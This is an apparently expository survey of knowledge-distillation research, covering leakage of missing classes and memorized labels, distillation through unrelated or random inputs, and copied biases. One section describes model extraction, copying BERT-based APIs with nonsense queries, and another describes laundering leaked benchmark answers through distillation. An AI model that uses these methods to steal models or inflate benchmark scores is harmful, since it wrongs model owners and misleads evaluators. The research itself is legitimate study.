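In *Bayes Conditional Distribution Estimation for Knowledge Distillation Based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2024), Ye, Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues removed five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes from the transfer set, and the student got none of the test images from those classes right. They then showed that a student trained with a different teacher could classify some of those images correctly.

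Their explanation concerns how much a teacher's outputs vary within a class. Let $P_x$ be the teacher's probabilities for an image $x$, and let $Q^y$ be their average over all images of class $y$. The variation is the average distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{CMI} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_x \,\|\, Q^y)\big]$$

This quantity is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the teacher's answer reveals about an image beyond its class. If it were zero, the teacher would give the same probabilities for every cat, and the student would learn that cats in general resemble dogs, but not which cats do. The student's target for "dog" would take only one value per class, which in the linear example would leave it with a handful of equations instead of one per image. Ordinary training pushes teachers toward this state. In a network that Ye and colleagues tracked on CIFAR-100,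 the variation within classes fell sharply late in training.

Ye and colleagues therefore took finished teachers and trained them briefly to increase this variation while keeping the right answers probable. For one CIFAR-100 teacher, the measure rose from 0.026 to 0.195, and accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 75.2%. On CIFAR-10, students of a retrained teacher recognized up to 84% of the images in a missing class. On CIFAR-100, they did as follows:

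| Classes missing from the transfer set | Accuracy on missing classes, ordinary teacher | Accuracy on missing classes, retrained teacher | Accuracy on the other classes, retrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2% | 25.6% | 75.1% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 32.8% | 75.8% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 30.6% | 76.2% |
| 30 | 1.1% | 21.7% | 80.3% |
| 40 | 1.7% | 23.7% | 80.8% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 22.3% | 82.5% |

Guessing among 100 classes would give 1% accuracy, so the ordinary teacher's students were at about chance. Accuracy on the remaining classes was almost identical for the two kinds of teacher.

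The zeros may exaggerate the difference between photographs and digits. Ye and colleagues report no bias correction, which on digits cut the error of the student trained on 7s and 8s from 47.3% to 13.2%. Their training also adds a hard-label loss to the soft targets, which pushes down the logits of all the missing classes on every image. They used a temperature of 4, which leaves small probabilities much smaller than a temperature of 20 does. An ordinary teacher's outputs might therefore contain more information about the missing classes than the scores show. But the retrained teacher succeeded under the same conditions, which suggests that much of the weakness lies in ordinary teachers' targets.

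### Random labels that a teacher memorized

A student can piece together the shape of a missing digit from other digits. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, asked whether soft targets also transmit facts that follow no pattern. They placed points at random in a plane and randomly gave each point one of three labels. A small teacher network memorized all the labels. The researchers then trained students of the same size on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. Because the labels were random, the students could not infer the labels of the test points from those of the training points.

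Students trained on the hard labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, which is what guessing gives, while students trained on the teacher's soft targets got about 50%. With 20 classes, the figures were about 6% and 66%.

The teacher's labels are random, but it stores all its memorized points in the same weights, so its probabilities at one point depend on how its class boundaries bend to fit neighboring points. A student that matches enough of these probabilities comes to resemble the whole teacher, including its outputs at points the student never saw. A precursor, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025), found the same effect in randomized real-world data, and in students that learned from similarities between the teacher's internal representations instead of its logits.

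Behrens and Zdeborová also ran a version of the omitted-digit experiment on random data with 100 classes. When they removed all examples of one class from the student's training data, the student still recognized held-out members of that class at a high rate. Then they kept the examples but set the class's probability to zero in the soft targets for examples of every other class. Accuracy on the other classes stayed almost normal, but accuracy on that class fell badly, so this student depended more on the class's probabilities in other classes' soft targets than on the class's own examples.

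The zeros in this test withhold information, but they also train the student to lower the logits of the zeroed classes, so some of the damage may come from false targets instead of missing ones. The same may be true of a related result, in which setting only the smallest of the 100 probabilities in each target to zero hurt students that would otherwise have recovered the teacher completely.

### Memorized answers and learned rules

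Behrens and Zdeborová next tested what happens when a task has a rule that the teacher has not learned. The task was to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The teacher, a one-layer transformer (a small version of the type of network behind language models), trained on 3,830 of the 12,769 possible pairs. Networks trained on this task first memorize their examples and learn the rule only much later, so they saved three teachers: one that had mostly memorized, one that had begun to learn the rule and one that had mastered it. They trained students on part of each teacher's 3,830 pairs, then tested them on the rest, which the teacher had memorized, and on pairs the teacher had never seen.

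At temperature 10, students of the first teacher did better on memorized pairs held out from their own training than on new pairs. When trained on a large enough share of the teacher's pairs, they got all the held-out ones right. On new pairs they did only as well as their teacher, even after training five times as long as it had. They had learned the teacher's memorized answers but, like the teacher, had not learned the rule. Students of the teacher that had mastered the rule learned it almost at once, from fewer examples than training on hard labels required.

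At temperature 0.1, the soft targets were nearly hard labels, and the choice of teacher stopped mattering. Students with enough data learned the rule and outperformed teachers that had only memorized, while students with too little data failed regardless of teacher. Lowering the temperature thus shifted students from copying the teacher's function toward learning the task from its labels.

### How many examples reveal the teacher

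For a linear classifier with two classes, the amount of data needed for full recovery follows from counting. Let the inputs have $d$ numbers each, so that the teacher has $d$ weights. Suppose it trains on $n$ examples with random labels, and the student receives a fraction $\rho$ of them with the teacher's logits. Each logit is one equation for the $d$ unknown weights. The student can solve for all of them once $\rho n$ reaches $d$. The teacher, for its part, can memorize only about $2d$ random labels when $d$ is large, by a theorem of Thomas Cover from 1965. The student therefore recovers every held-out label when

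$$\frac{d}{\rho} \le n \le 2d$$

Behrens and Zdeborová tested this with $d = 1{,}600$ and $\rho = 0.8$. The formula gives a range from 2,000 to 3,200 examples, and they measured about 2,020 to 3,140. At the lower end, the student sees 1,600 examples and gets the other 400 right, although their labels are random. Under the condition, the two limits cross if the student sees less than half of the teacher's examples. Below the lower limit, the student recovers only part of the teacher's weights, as in Phuong and Lampert's theorem, and does somewhat better than chance. Above the upper limit, it can still copy the teacher, but the teacher gets some of the labels wrong.

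More classes widen the range. With $c$ classes, the teacher has $c$ times as many weights, but each soft target also supplies $c$ numbers, so the student needs about as many examples as before. In the experiments, the number of labels the teacher could memorize grew roughly as $c/\log c$.

In one set of runs with 100 classes, a student with a hidden layer stayed for a while at an accuracy well above chance on held-out items, then suddenly jumped to 100% on both its own examples and the held-out ones. Behrens and Zdeborová compared it with a control student whose soft targets they had shuffled among examples of the same class, so that it could learn only by memorizing them. Just before the jump, the two students had similar accuracy on their own training examples, which suggests that the first student had also been memorizing until it found the teacher's function.

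### Memorized facts in language models

Behrens and Zdeborová also tested GPT-2, a pretrained language model. Each input was a string of three random numbers between 1 and 1,000, again randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. They fine-tuned the teacher on 6,000 of these strings, then trained students on its soft targets for some of the strings, at temperature 20.

| Share of strings the student saw | Accuracy on the strings it did not see |
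|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |
| Guessing | 0.1% |

Trained on a fifth of the strings, the student correctly classified about 1,000 of the 4,800 it had not seen. It did not reach full recovery in any setting tested, although the smaller networks had. Teacher and student both started from a pretrained GPT-2, which may have made the teacher easier to copy, but the test included no student with a different starting point for comparison.

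The results are very different for ordinary text. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text. They then used its full probabilities to distill it into a 1.4-billion-parameter student on the same passages. They counted a passage as memorized if a model given its first 50 tokens reproduced the next 50 exactly. The teacher had memorized 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size, trained without a teacher, had not. The student had memorized 18 of them (0.9%), even though it had trained on all of them.

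The two results measure different things. A student that has picked up a weak trace of a fact can name the right class out of 1,000 more often than chance, but it will rarely get 50 tokens in a row right. Borkar and colleagues' student was also about a ninth of its teacher's size, and it was learning from text with many regularities, which it could learn without memorizing particular passages. Raising the temperature reduced memorization in the language models, probably because softer targets give more weight to alternative next words, but it increased the leak in the addition experiment. Behrens and Zdeborová limit their claims to synthetic data and mostly small models. Whether an outsider could use such leaks to tell which examples a teacher trained on is a separate problem, called membership inference.

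Distillation can pass on test answers that the student never saw. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained teachers on the test questions of GPQA, a benchmark of very difficult science questions with four possible answers each. They then distilled the teachers into students using only questions from a medical exam dataset. A two-layer BERT student scored 73.9% on GPQA, compared with 25.8%, about the rate of guessing, after ordinary training on such questions. When distilled on reading-comprehension questions instead, it scored 69.2%. The leak was much smaller in larger, more modern students. LLaMA 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters scored between 30% and 39%.

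The size of this effect depends on the benchmark. Luo, Vázquez and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?*, repeated the test on eight classification benchmarks. The gain from a contaminated teacher was always smaller than the gain from training on the test data directly, and it was statistically significant on only two of the eight. When they made the training data less like the test data on two benchmarks with negligible leaks, the leaks grew. The teacher's memorized answers add little when the student's own data already teach it the task. This fits the BERT result, since medical exam questions had taught that model nothing useful about GPQA, so almost any trace of the leaked answers would raise its score.

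## Distillation through unrelated, random and synthetic inputs

A BERT student distilled on medical exam questions, none of them from GPQA, picked up leaked GPQA answers from its teacher. Other researchers have replaced the whole transfer set with unrelated photographs, computer-drawn patterns, random pixels or strings of random words, and the student still learned much of the teacher's ability. This works because distillation copies the function that turns the teacher's inputs into probabilities. The inputs have to show how the teacher's outputs vary, but they need not include any examples of the task.

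### Inputs as probes

A student can learn from a linear teacher using almost any inputs, because Phuong and Lampert's theorem only requires enough linearly independent examples. Random inputs almost always meet this condition, so noise works as well as photographs.

In a deep network, many units stay silent until an input contains enough of some feature, and probes that never wake a unit reveal nothing about it. Suppose the teacher computes one logit from two features as

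$$v = x_1 + 5\max(0,\; x_2 - 3)$$

If $x_2$ is below 3 in every transfer input, the second term is always zero, and a student that learns $z = x_1$ matches the teacher perfectly on those inputs. But on a real image with features (1, 5), the teacher's logit is 11 and the student's is 1. Adding inputs with $x_2$ above 3 would help, whatever they depict, while adding more of the same kind would not. Whether a transfer set works therefore depends on which parts of the teacher it activates.

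### Unrelated photographs

Distilling a CIFAR-10 classifier through unrelated images takes five steps:

1. Freeze the trained teacher.
2. Collect unlabeled images of anything at all, such as house numbers, and resize them to fit the teacher's input.
3. Record the teacher's probabilities for each image. A house number might come out as 40% "truck" and 25% "ship".
4. Train a student to match these probabilities. There is no hard-label loss, because a house number has no correct answer among the ten classes.
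5. Test the student on real CIFAR-10 photographs.

Kulkarni, Patil and Karande (2017), in *Knowledge Distillation using Unlabeled Mismatched Images*, trained students on images unrelated to the teacher's task. One teacher recognized 99.1% of handwritten digits. A student with the same architecture reached 98.1% when trained only on grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs and 84.5% when trained only on random pixels. They also distilled a CIFAR-10 teacher into a smaller student, using 5,000 images from one of several sources. The student's accuracy was 12.5% with noise, 16.1% with digits, 22.8% with simple shapes, 30.4% with house numbers, 37.1% with textures and 42.9% with varied photographs, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy rose with how visually complex the images look, and Kulkarni and colleagues concluded that complexity makes a transfer set effective.

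Menghani and Ravi (2019), in *Learning from a Teacher using Unlabeled Data*, called the procedure "blind distillation". They used pictures of clothing to transfer digit recognition between two networks. One was a convolutional network, which scans the image with small filters, and the other was a smaller, fully connected network.

| Teacher (accuracy) | Student | Student's accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|
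| Convolutional (99.5%) | Convolutional | 96.2% |
| Convolutional (99.5%) | Fully connected | 68.6% |
| Fully connected (97.69%) | Fully connected | 84% |
| Fully connected (97.69%) | Convolutional | 89.45% |

Each student did better with a teacher of its own type, even the fully connected student, although the convolutional teacher was more accurate. Menghani and Ravi suggest that the two types extract different features. In these experiments, a mismatch in architecture lowered accuracy but did not prevent transfer.

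### Balancing the inputs by the teacher's answers

A teacher assigns unrelated images unevenly to its classes. It may put most images of house numbers in two or three classes, and the student then learns little about the boundaries between the rest. *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation* (Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty) corrects this with a filter that gives each class a quota of $N/C$ images, where $N$ is the size of the transfer set and $C$ is the number of classes. The filter takes images one at a time and keeps an image only if the teacher's top class for it still has room. The image need not resemble that class. When one image collection runs out, the filter moves on to the next. Each image requires one pass through the teacher.

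The table shows the students' accuracy when the researchers also rotated, flipped and otherwise varied the images. The teachers scored 83.03% on CIFAR-10 and 79.05% on CIFAR-100. Students distilled on the teachers' own training data scored 81.78% and 69.65%.

| Transfer set | Balanced | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | No | 47.50% | 3.30% |
| Noise | Yes | 67.40% | 18.20% |
| House numbers | No | 72.33% | 40.59% |
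| House numbers and varied photographs | Yes | 79.19% | 67.18% |

The two noise rows use the same kind of input, so they are the better evidence for balancing. The last two rows differ in their images as well as their balance, because the filter filled the empty classes with photographs from TinyImageNet, a collection of 200 kinds of object. A supplementary test without image variations showed that most of the apparent gain from balancing natural images came from using better images. On CIFAR-10, house numbers alone gave 40.46%, and adding TinyImageNet to balance them gave 64.90%. But TinyImageNet alone, unbalanced, gave 66.94%, and balancing it with house numbers raised this only to 70.58%.

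TinyImageNet may include some of the CIFAR-10 classes, so Nayak and colleagues also tried datasets that contain none of them. A student trained on a combination of house numbers and celebrity faces correctly classified 75.87% of CIFAR-10's images of airplanes, frogs, trucks and other objects.

### Long training and a single photograph

Unrelated images need more training than related ones. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Distillation: A Good Teacher Is Patient and Consistent*, treated distillation as "function matching" and concluded that teacher and student should receive the same version of each image, with identical crops and distortions. Many pipelines compute the teacher's output once, for the undistorted image, and reuse it for every distorted copy, which gives the student wrong values of the teacher's function. When the teacher's output is for the distorted image itself,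 even severe distortion does no harm. They therefore also used mixup, which blends random pairs of images, to create inputs that lie between real photographs.

Their other rule was to train for a very long time. A ResNet-50 student reached 82.31% accuracy after 9,600 passes through ImageNet, a standard set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Its much larger teacher had 83.0%. On smaller datasets, students did not overfit even after a million passes.

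Beyer and colleagues also tested unrelated inputs. A student trained only on photographs of food, with the teacher's probabilities for 37 breeds of cat and dog, learned to identify the breed of about 30% of real pets, compared with under 3% for guessing. Images that overlapped with the task worked almost as well as the original data, though sometimes only after extra training.

Asano and Saeed (2021), in *The Augmented Image Prior*, trained randomly initialized students on crops of a single photograph. They rotated, sheared and recolored the crops, and mixed them further during training. A student of a CIFAR-10 teacher reached 94.14% accuracy, compared with 95.26% when trained on the 50,000 original images. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 73.80% and 78.06%. On ImageNet, the student reached 69.0%, half a point below its teacher, although its photograph, of a busy city street, showed almost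 none of the 1,000 classes.

The ImageNet student was a much larger network than its teacher, a ResNet-18. A stronger teacher gave a worse result. After 200 passes, a ResNet-50 student scored 66.2% when taught by the ResNet-18 and 55.5% when taught by another ResNet-50. Asano and Saeed did not isolate the cause, but a more accurate teacher probably computes a more complicated function, which takes longer to copy from crops.

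The choice of picture mattered as well. For a smaller CIFAR student, they compared five source images of between 1.1 and 4.9 million pixels:

| Source image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 69.30% | 19.50% |
| Space telescope photograph | 88.18% | 39.68% |
| Bridge | 92.24% | 57.87% |
| City street | 93.13% | 64.85% |
| Animals | 93.28% | 66.12% |

Asano and Saeed also plotted a student's internal features for the crops and for real CIFAR-10 photographs. The crops clustered in the center with the photographs around them, so the student was extrapolating. It was often much more confident on photographs than on any crop. Asano and Saeed suggest that it had learned many separate cues for each class, and that a crop triggers a few of these at a time while a real object triggers them all at once.

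The students learned a good deal even from the teacher's top answers alone. Without any probabilities, the smaller student reached 91.89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 instead of 93.32%, and 60.75% on CIFAR-100 instead of 68.69%. The drop on ImageNet was much larger, from 69.0% to 43.8%. Dark knowledge thus mattered more when there were more classes.

### Computer-generated patterns and pure noise

Frank and Davis (2024), in *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?*, compared many kinds of transfer set under the same conditions. They trained a ResNet50 teacher on each of six tasks, then distilled it into smaller networks using up to 50,000 images from one source at a time. Three of the sources contained no photographs:

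- Shader images are abstract, textured patterns drawn by 1,089 short graphics programs.
- "Leaves" images consist of overlapping circles, squares and triangles in random flat colors.
- Noise images have independent random pixels, whose average color and spread match those of the teacher's training data.

Frank and Davis chose images from all three sources by the teacher's top answer, as Nayak and colleagues had. When the teacher rarely gave a particular answer, they repeated the few images that produced it. They distorted the synthetic images heavily, applied mixup and trained for 400 passes at temperature 20. The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet18 students on real test photographs.

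| Teacher's task | Teacher | Original data | Shaders | Leaves | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.48% | 95.98% | 94.02% | 92.08% | 69.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.45% | 78.35% | 73.27% | 66.02% | 22.09% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 65.66% | 67.14% | 56.89% | 28.03% | 5.37% |
| Satellite images (10 land types) | 97.80% | 98.60% | 98.45% | 98.05% | 54.55% |
| Pets (37 breeds) | 91.39% | 86.80% | 72.59% | 42.19% | 3.43% |
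| Aircraft (100 models) | 91.27% | 89.62% | 69.21% | 40.71% | 1.11% |

Random guessing would give about 2.7% accuracy on pets and 1% on aircraft, so the students learned almost nothing about either from noise. A network trained on shader images classified 69% of aircraft correctly without ever training on a picture of one.

These students started from fresh random weights, and none had its teacher's architecture. A second set of students, with other architectures, scored lower on most tasks but showed the same pattern. The students matched the teacher's probabilities for the same classes on which Frank and Davis later tested them, so the targets contained information about aircraft even though the pictures did not. In subliminal learning, by contrast, the transferred trait is not what the training data is about, and the student needs an initialization that matches its teacher's.

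Distilling on photographs could work worse than distilling on noise. A student trained on the CIFAR-10 teacher's outputs for aircraft photographs scored 11.39%, barely above chance, presumably because the teacher classified nearly all of them as airplanes.

### What makes a transfer set work

Frank and Davis compare distillation to reconstructing a signal from samples, which gives the wrong result if there are too few samples or they come from the wrong places. They list four properties of a good distillation dataset, based mainly on further experiments with the CIFAR-10 teacher.

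The set should draw every answer from the teacher about equally often. To measure this, they take the share $p_c$ of images for which class $c$ is the teacher's top answer and divide the entropy of these shares by its maximum:

$$\frac{-\sum_c p_c \log p_c}{\log C}$$

A set that the teacher spreads evenly across all classes scores 1, and one that it splits equally between two of ten classes scores $\log 2 / \log 10$, or 0.30. For the CIFAR-10 teacher, the original data scored 0.999, shaders 0.939, leaves 0.801 and photographs of food 0.711, while the worst set scored 0.116. The score doesn't fully determine how well the student learns, since the student trained on food was slightly more accurate (93.24%) than the one trained on leaves. In a direct test on 20,000 shader images, the student reached 88.93% with an uneven selection and 90.34% with a balanced one.

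Within each class, the images should also cover as much of the teacher's decision region as possible. Coverage mattered far more than class balance. Shader images gave 31.84% accuracy without distortion or mixup and 94.02% with both. For real CIFAR-10 images, the best and worst settings differed by only 8.7 points.

The third property is visual complexity, which explains why textured shaders work better than flat leaves, and leaves work better than noise. This agrees with what Kulkarni and colleagues found seven years earlier.

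The fourth is information about the boundaries between classes, which can come from soft targets or from images near a boundary. When Frank and Davis replaced the soft targets with only the teacher's top answer, students trained on real CIFAR-10 images did no worse (96.09% accuracy, compared with 95.98%), but the accuracy of students trained on shaders fell from 94.02% to 91.68%. The probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers seem to matter more when the inputs are very different from the task's data.

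They then deliberately created boundary images by altering each image slightly until the teacher's answer changed. They kept versions from just before and just after the change, along with versions further inside each class. Students trained on the altered aircraft photographs reached 88.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.39% for the unaltered photographs. The method failed where the original images were too uniform for a fine-grained task. Students trained to classify aircraft using satellite images reached only 7.17% with the unaltered images and 10.74% with the altered ones.

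The shader results also depend on the teacher. When Frank and Davis used a more accurate vision transformer (98.54% on CIFAR-10) as the teacher, the shader-trained student reached only 83.30%. Tripling the training time added more than seven percentage points, so part of the shortfall came from too little training.

### Why noise is a poor probe

Distillation on noise worked tolerably on digits, poorly on CIFAR-100 and not at all on ImageNet, where Asano and Saeed's student stayed at 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing. This decline probably has several causes.

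One explanation for why noise images work less well than photographs is that a teacher tends to give most of them the same few answers. Balancing the answers corrects this, but balanced noise still did much worse than balanced photographs. Another is that random pixels contain hardly any of the edges and blobs that the first layers of a convolutional network detect, so much of the teacher stays inactive, as in the example with two features. Kulkarni and colleagues found that noise worked almost as well as photographs in fully connected networks, whose units also respond to random pixels.

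*The Knowledge Within* (2019) describes a mechanical problem with training a student on noise. Many image networks contain batch normalization layers, which rescale each internal signal using an average and spread estimated during training. A student trained on noise estimates these values from noise, so the layers rescale the signals from real photographs wrongly.

Whether noise works as an input also depends on the network's depth. *Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) reports that Gaussian noise cannot distill a whole deep network but can distill one piece at a time. When researchers cut a ResNet-20 into shallow blocks and feed noise directly into each one, student blocks learn to imitate them, because a shallow block computes a simpler function. Noise also works in one subliminal-learning experiment, but there the teacher and student share an initialization and the student copies only auxiliary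 logits.

Current work starts from synthetic patterns and improves them. Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus (2026), in *IDeaL*, distilled four vision transformers into one student by matching their internal features instead of class probabilities. Leaves images worked best of the synthetic sources they tried. They then adjusted the pixels to make the teachers' representations differ as much as possible, both between patches of the same image and between images. With a million such images, the student outperformed the weakest teacher on every task except classification on ImageNet, which all the teachers had trained on. A set of 1,000 synthetic images matched or beat 1,000 real ones, but students trained on large sets of real images still did better. Dataset distillation takes this optimization of inputs much further.

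### Copying language models with nonsense

In model extraction, an outsider sends queries to a model and trains a copy on the answers, which is distillation without the owner's cooperation. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) used nonsensical queries to copy BERT-large models fine-tuned for four language tasks. For sentiment classification, each query was a sequence of words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary.

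For tasks with two-part inputs, the random text needed a little structure. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Krishna and colleagues made the second sentence by replacing three random words in the first. For question answering, they generated a random passage, picked words from it, and added a question word at the front and a question mark at the end. One such question was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?", and the victim model answered with a string of words from the passage.

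The copies trained on as many queries as the victim had training examples. A second version used real Wikipedia text in the queries, though the questions were still scrambled.

| Task | Victim | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative sentiment | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% |
| Finding an answer in a passage (F1 score) | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
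| Yes-or-no questions | 76.1% | Training failed | 66.8% |

The F1 score measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Using ten times as many random-word queries raised it to 85.8. The yes-or-no result was the weak one, since always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%. Krishna and colleagues estimated that each of the first three attacks would cost between $62 and $388 at commercial prices. Hiding the probabilities would barely have protected the victim models, because copies that received only the top answers to Wikipedia-based queries lost less than one point on each of the three classification tasks.

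The copies were better at the task than at matching the victim's answers. On new random-word questions, generated the same way as its training questions, the copy's answers overlapped with the victim's at an F1 of only 50.5. The victims' answers to such questions were partly accidental, since five victims that differed only in their random seeds agreed at 96.9 F1 on their training questions but at 41.2 on random-word questions. Random-word questions on which the five agreed made better training data than the others, presumably because the agreed answers reflected what all five had learned from the task. Even on these questions, three human annotators matched the victims' answers only 22% of the time.

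In the main experiments, the copy and the victim both started from the same public BERT-large weights, unlike the image students. The copying could therefore have depended on this shared start, as subliminal learning does. Krishna and colleagues ran two checks on the passage task. With random-word queries, a copy that started from XLNet, a different pretrained language model, reached 80.9 F1, compared with 79.1 for one that started from BERT. QANet, a small network trained from scratch without any pretrained word representations, reached only 43.2 on random-word queries. Its size was not the obstacle, because it reached 70.3 when it learned the victim's answers to real questions. The copies needed some prior knowledge of language, but it did not have to come from the same pretrained model as the victim's.

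### Few questions, or none

Language models that write long answers need even fewer external inputs, because the student can generate inputs itself. In on-policy distillation, the student answers a question, and the teacher gives its next-token probabilities at every position in the answer. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free On-Policy Distillation*, measured how many questions this requires. They tested two pairs of models and scored each student by its average on six mathematics benchmarks.

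| Questions | Teacher is the student after reinforcement learning | Teacher is a larger model of the same family |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 real ones | 56.4 | 47.4 |
| 8 real ones | 56.3 | 47.7 |
| 64 written by the teacher | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| None (empty prompt) | 56.0 | 35.4 |

Li and colleagues report each run's best score on the benchmarks themselves, which somewhat inflates every result. Training on a single question still gave 62% of the full gain in the first pair and 84% in the second. One question can produce this much gain because the student answers it differently each time, and each answer contains thousands of new positions for the teacher to evaluate. The subject hardly mattered either, since programming problems with the mathematical ones removed gave 96% and 92% of the gain in mathematics.

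The empty prompt worked for the first pair and almost completely failed for the second. Li and colleagues sampled 1,024 responses to an empty prompt from each student before training. The first student made up a question and tried to answer it in 62.0% of its responses, so its own questions served as probes. The second did this in 0.1%, and in one example it asked the user for a question.

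## Biases, invariances and weaknesses copied by image classifiers

Two image classifiers with the same accuracy may recognize a cat by different features, one by its outline and the other by its fur, and their mistakes may affect different groups of people. Accuracy alone therefore does not show what else a student has copied from its teacher.

Some of a teacher's traits are visible in the targets. If a teacher often misjudges one group of faces and the transfer set contains such faces, the student trains on those misjudgments. Other traits appear only on inputs outside the transfer set. For example, a teacher may ignore changes of color while the student trains only on photographs in their natural colors. Copying this second kind of trait is the closer precedent for subliminal learning, where the training data do not show the trait either.

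### Errors that appear in the targets

Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, trained networks to classify the gender of faces from seven racial groups. The teacher's training data had 4,000 faces from each of six groups and none from the seventh. The student's data had 3,850 faces, including 2,000 from the seventh group. When trained without a teacher, the student network was about equally accurate on all groups. The teacher was more accurate on average but relatively poor on the seventh group. Distillation made the student more accurate overall but helped less on the seventh group, making a roughly fair classifier unfair.

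Distillation can affect image classes as unevenly as it affects groups of people. In *Teacher's pet*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) used a ResNet-34 as both teacher and student on ImageNet. Distillation raised average accuracy by 0.4 points but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes by 2.6 points. Those classes have only 500 test images together, so the drop amounts to about 13 images, but the worst classes lost accuracy in all six combinations of network sizes, by between 0.4 and 3.8 points.

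Whether distillation harms the weakest classes depends on the data. On CIFAR-100, it improved the ten worst classes along with the rest. Lukasik and colleagues then removed images until the most common class had 100 times as many as the rarest. On this version, distillation raised average accuracy from 43.2% to 45.4% but lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 2.3% to 0.9%. On an equally uneven version of CIFAR-10, the worst class improved, so the rarity of a class alone does not predict whether distillation will harm it.

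Lukasik and colleagues trace the damage to classes on which the teacher is confidently wrong. The student reproduced these errors on test images and often made them worse. The training targets only partly reflect these errors, because a large teacher classifies nearly all its own training images correctly. The student seems to pick them up by generalizing as the teacher does. Balancing the classes in the transfer set may not prevent this. *FERD* (2025) reports that students of attack-resistant teachers did well and badly on the same classes as their teachers, even though the synthetic training images covered all classes equally.

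One remedy is to trust the teacher less where it is weak. Lukasik and colleagues gave the soft-target loss a separate weight for each class $y$:

$$\alpha_y = \max\Big(0,\; \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y}\Big[p_y(x) - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k \neq y} p_k(x)\Big]\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the teacher's output on held-out images and $N$ is the number of classes. The hard label gets the remaining weight, $1 - \alpha_y$. On the uneven CIFAR-100, this raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2%, better than hard labels or ordinary distillation.

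### Temperature and fairness

Temperature changes how much of the teacher's pattern the student copies. In *What's Left After Distillation?*, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) distilled a ResNet-50 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, with five runs per setting. They divided each class's accuracy by the model's overall accuracy and counted the classes whose ratio differed significantly between two models.

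They also distilled classifiers that decide whether a celebrity in a photograph is smiling. Their fairness measure, the equalized odds difference, is the larger of two gaps between people labeled young and everyone else, one in how often the model recognizes a real smile and one in how often it reports a smile that isn't there.

| Temperature | ImageNet classes differing from the independent student | ImageNet classes differing from the teacher | Fairness gap, smiling task |
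|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 314 | 5.67 points |
| 5 | 190 | 218 | 5.39 points |
| 10 | 408 | 86 | 4.98 points |

With 1,000 classes and a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would flag about 50 classes. The student's class pattern was therefore close to an independent student's at temperature 2 and close to the teacher's at temperature 10.

The teacher's fairness gap was 4.69 points and the independent student's was 6.11, so closer imitation made the student fairer. The teacher was fairer than the independent student in every dataset that Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used to measure fairness. With an unfair teacher, such as the one in the face experiment, a higher temperature might well make the student less fair.

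Imitation does not fully explain the student's behavior. The gap between the two age groups in how often the model answered "smiling" was 9.41 points for the teacher but 8.86 for the student at temperature 10. The trend toward fairness did not hold at temperatures of 20 to 40, where the targets are almost uniform. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that common remedies for a biased teacher, including temperature scaling, still train the student to imitate the teacher.

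### Habits that the training images do not show

To test whether distillation transfers behavior on inputs unlike those in the transfer set, Ojha and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 teacher on ImageNet photographs with randomly altered brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. They distilled it into a ResNet-18 using photographs without these alterations. They then recolored 50,000 other photographs and measured how often each network's classification stayed the same. It did for 92.5% of photographs with the teacher, 71.3% with the independent student and 82.1% with the distilled student.

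A student of an ordinary ResNet-50, trained without the color changes, reached only 74.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from this teacher's insensitivity to color. The control matters because distillation can also give a student properties its teacher lacks. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (2026) reports that distillation with blended images gave students such a property, which made them more resistant to smooth image corruptions.

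Ojha and colleagues tested several other properties in the same way:

- **Image regions.** For 5,000 images, they computed heat maps of the pixels that most affected each network's answer. The teacher's map resembled the distilled student's more often than the independent student's.
- **Cropping.** The teacher had trained on random crops and the students only on central ones. Two random crops, each covering 30% of a photograph, got the same answer from the independent student 50.3% of the time and from the distilled student 56.3%.
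- **Shape over texture.** A teacher trained on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings relied on shape in about 81% of its correct decisions on images with conflicting cues, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. An independent student did so in 21%. Distillation on ordinary photographs raised this to 26%, or to 50% when the teacher's targets had most of the weight in the loss. With that weight, ImageNet accuracy also fell from 70.0% to 61.5%, close to the teacher's 60.2%.
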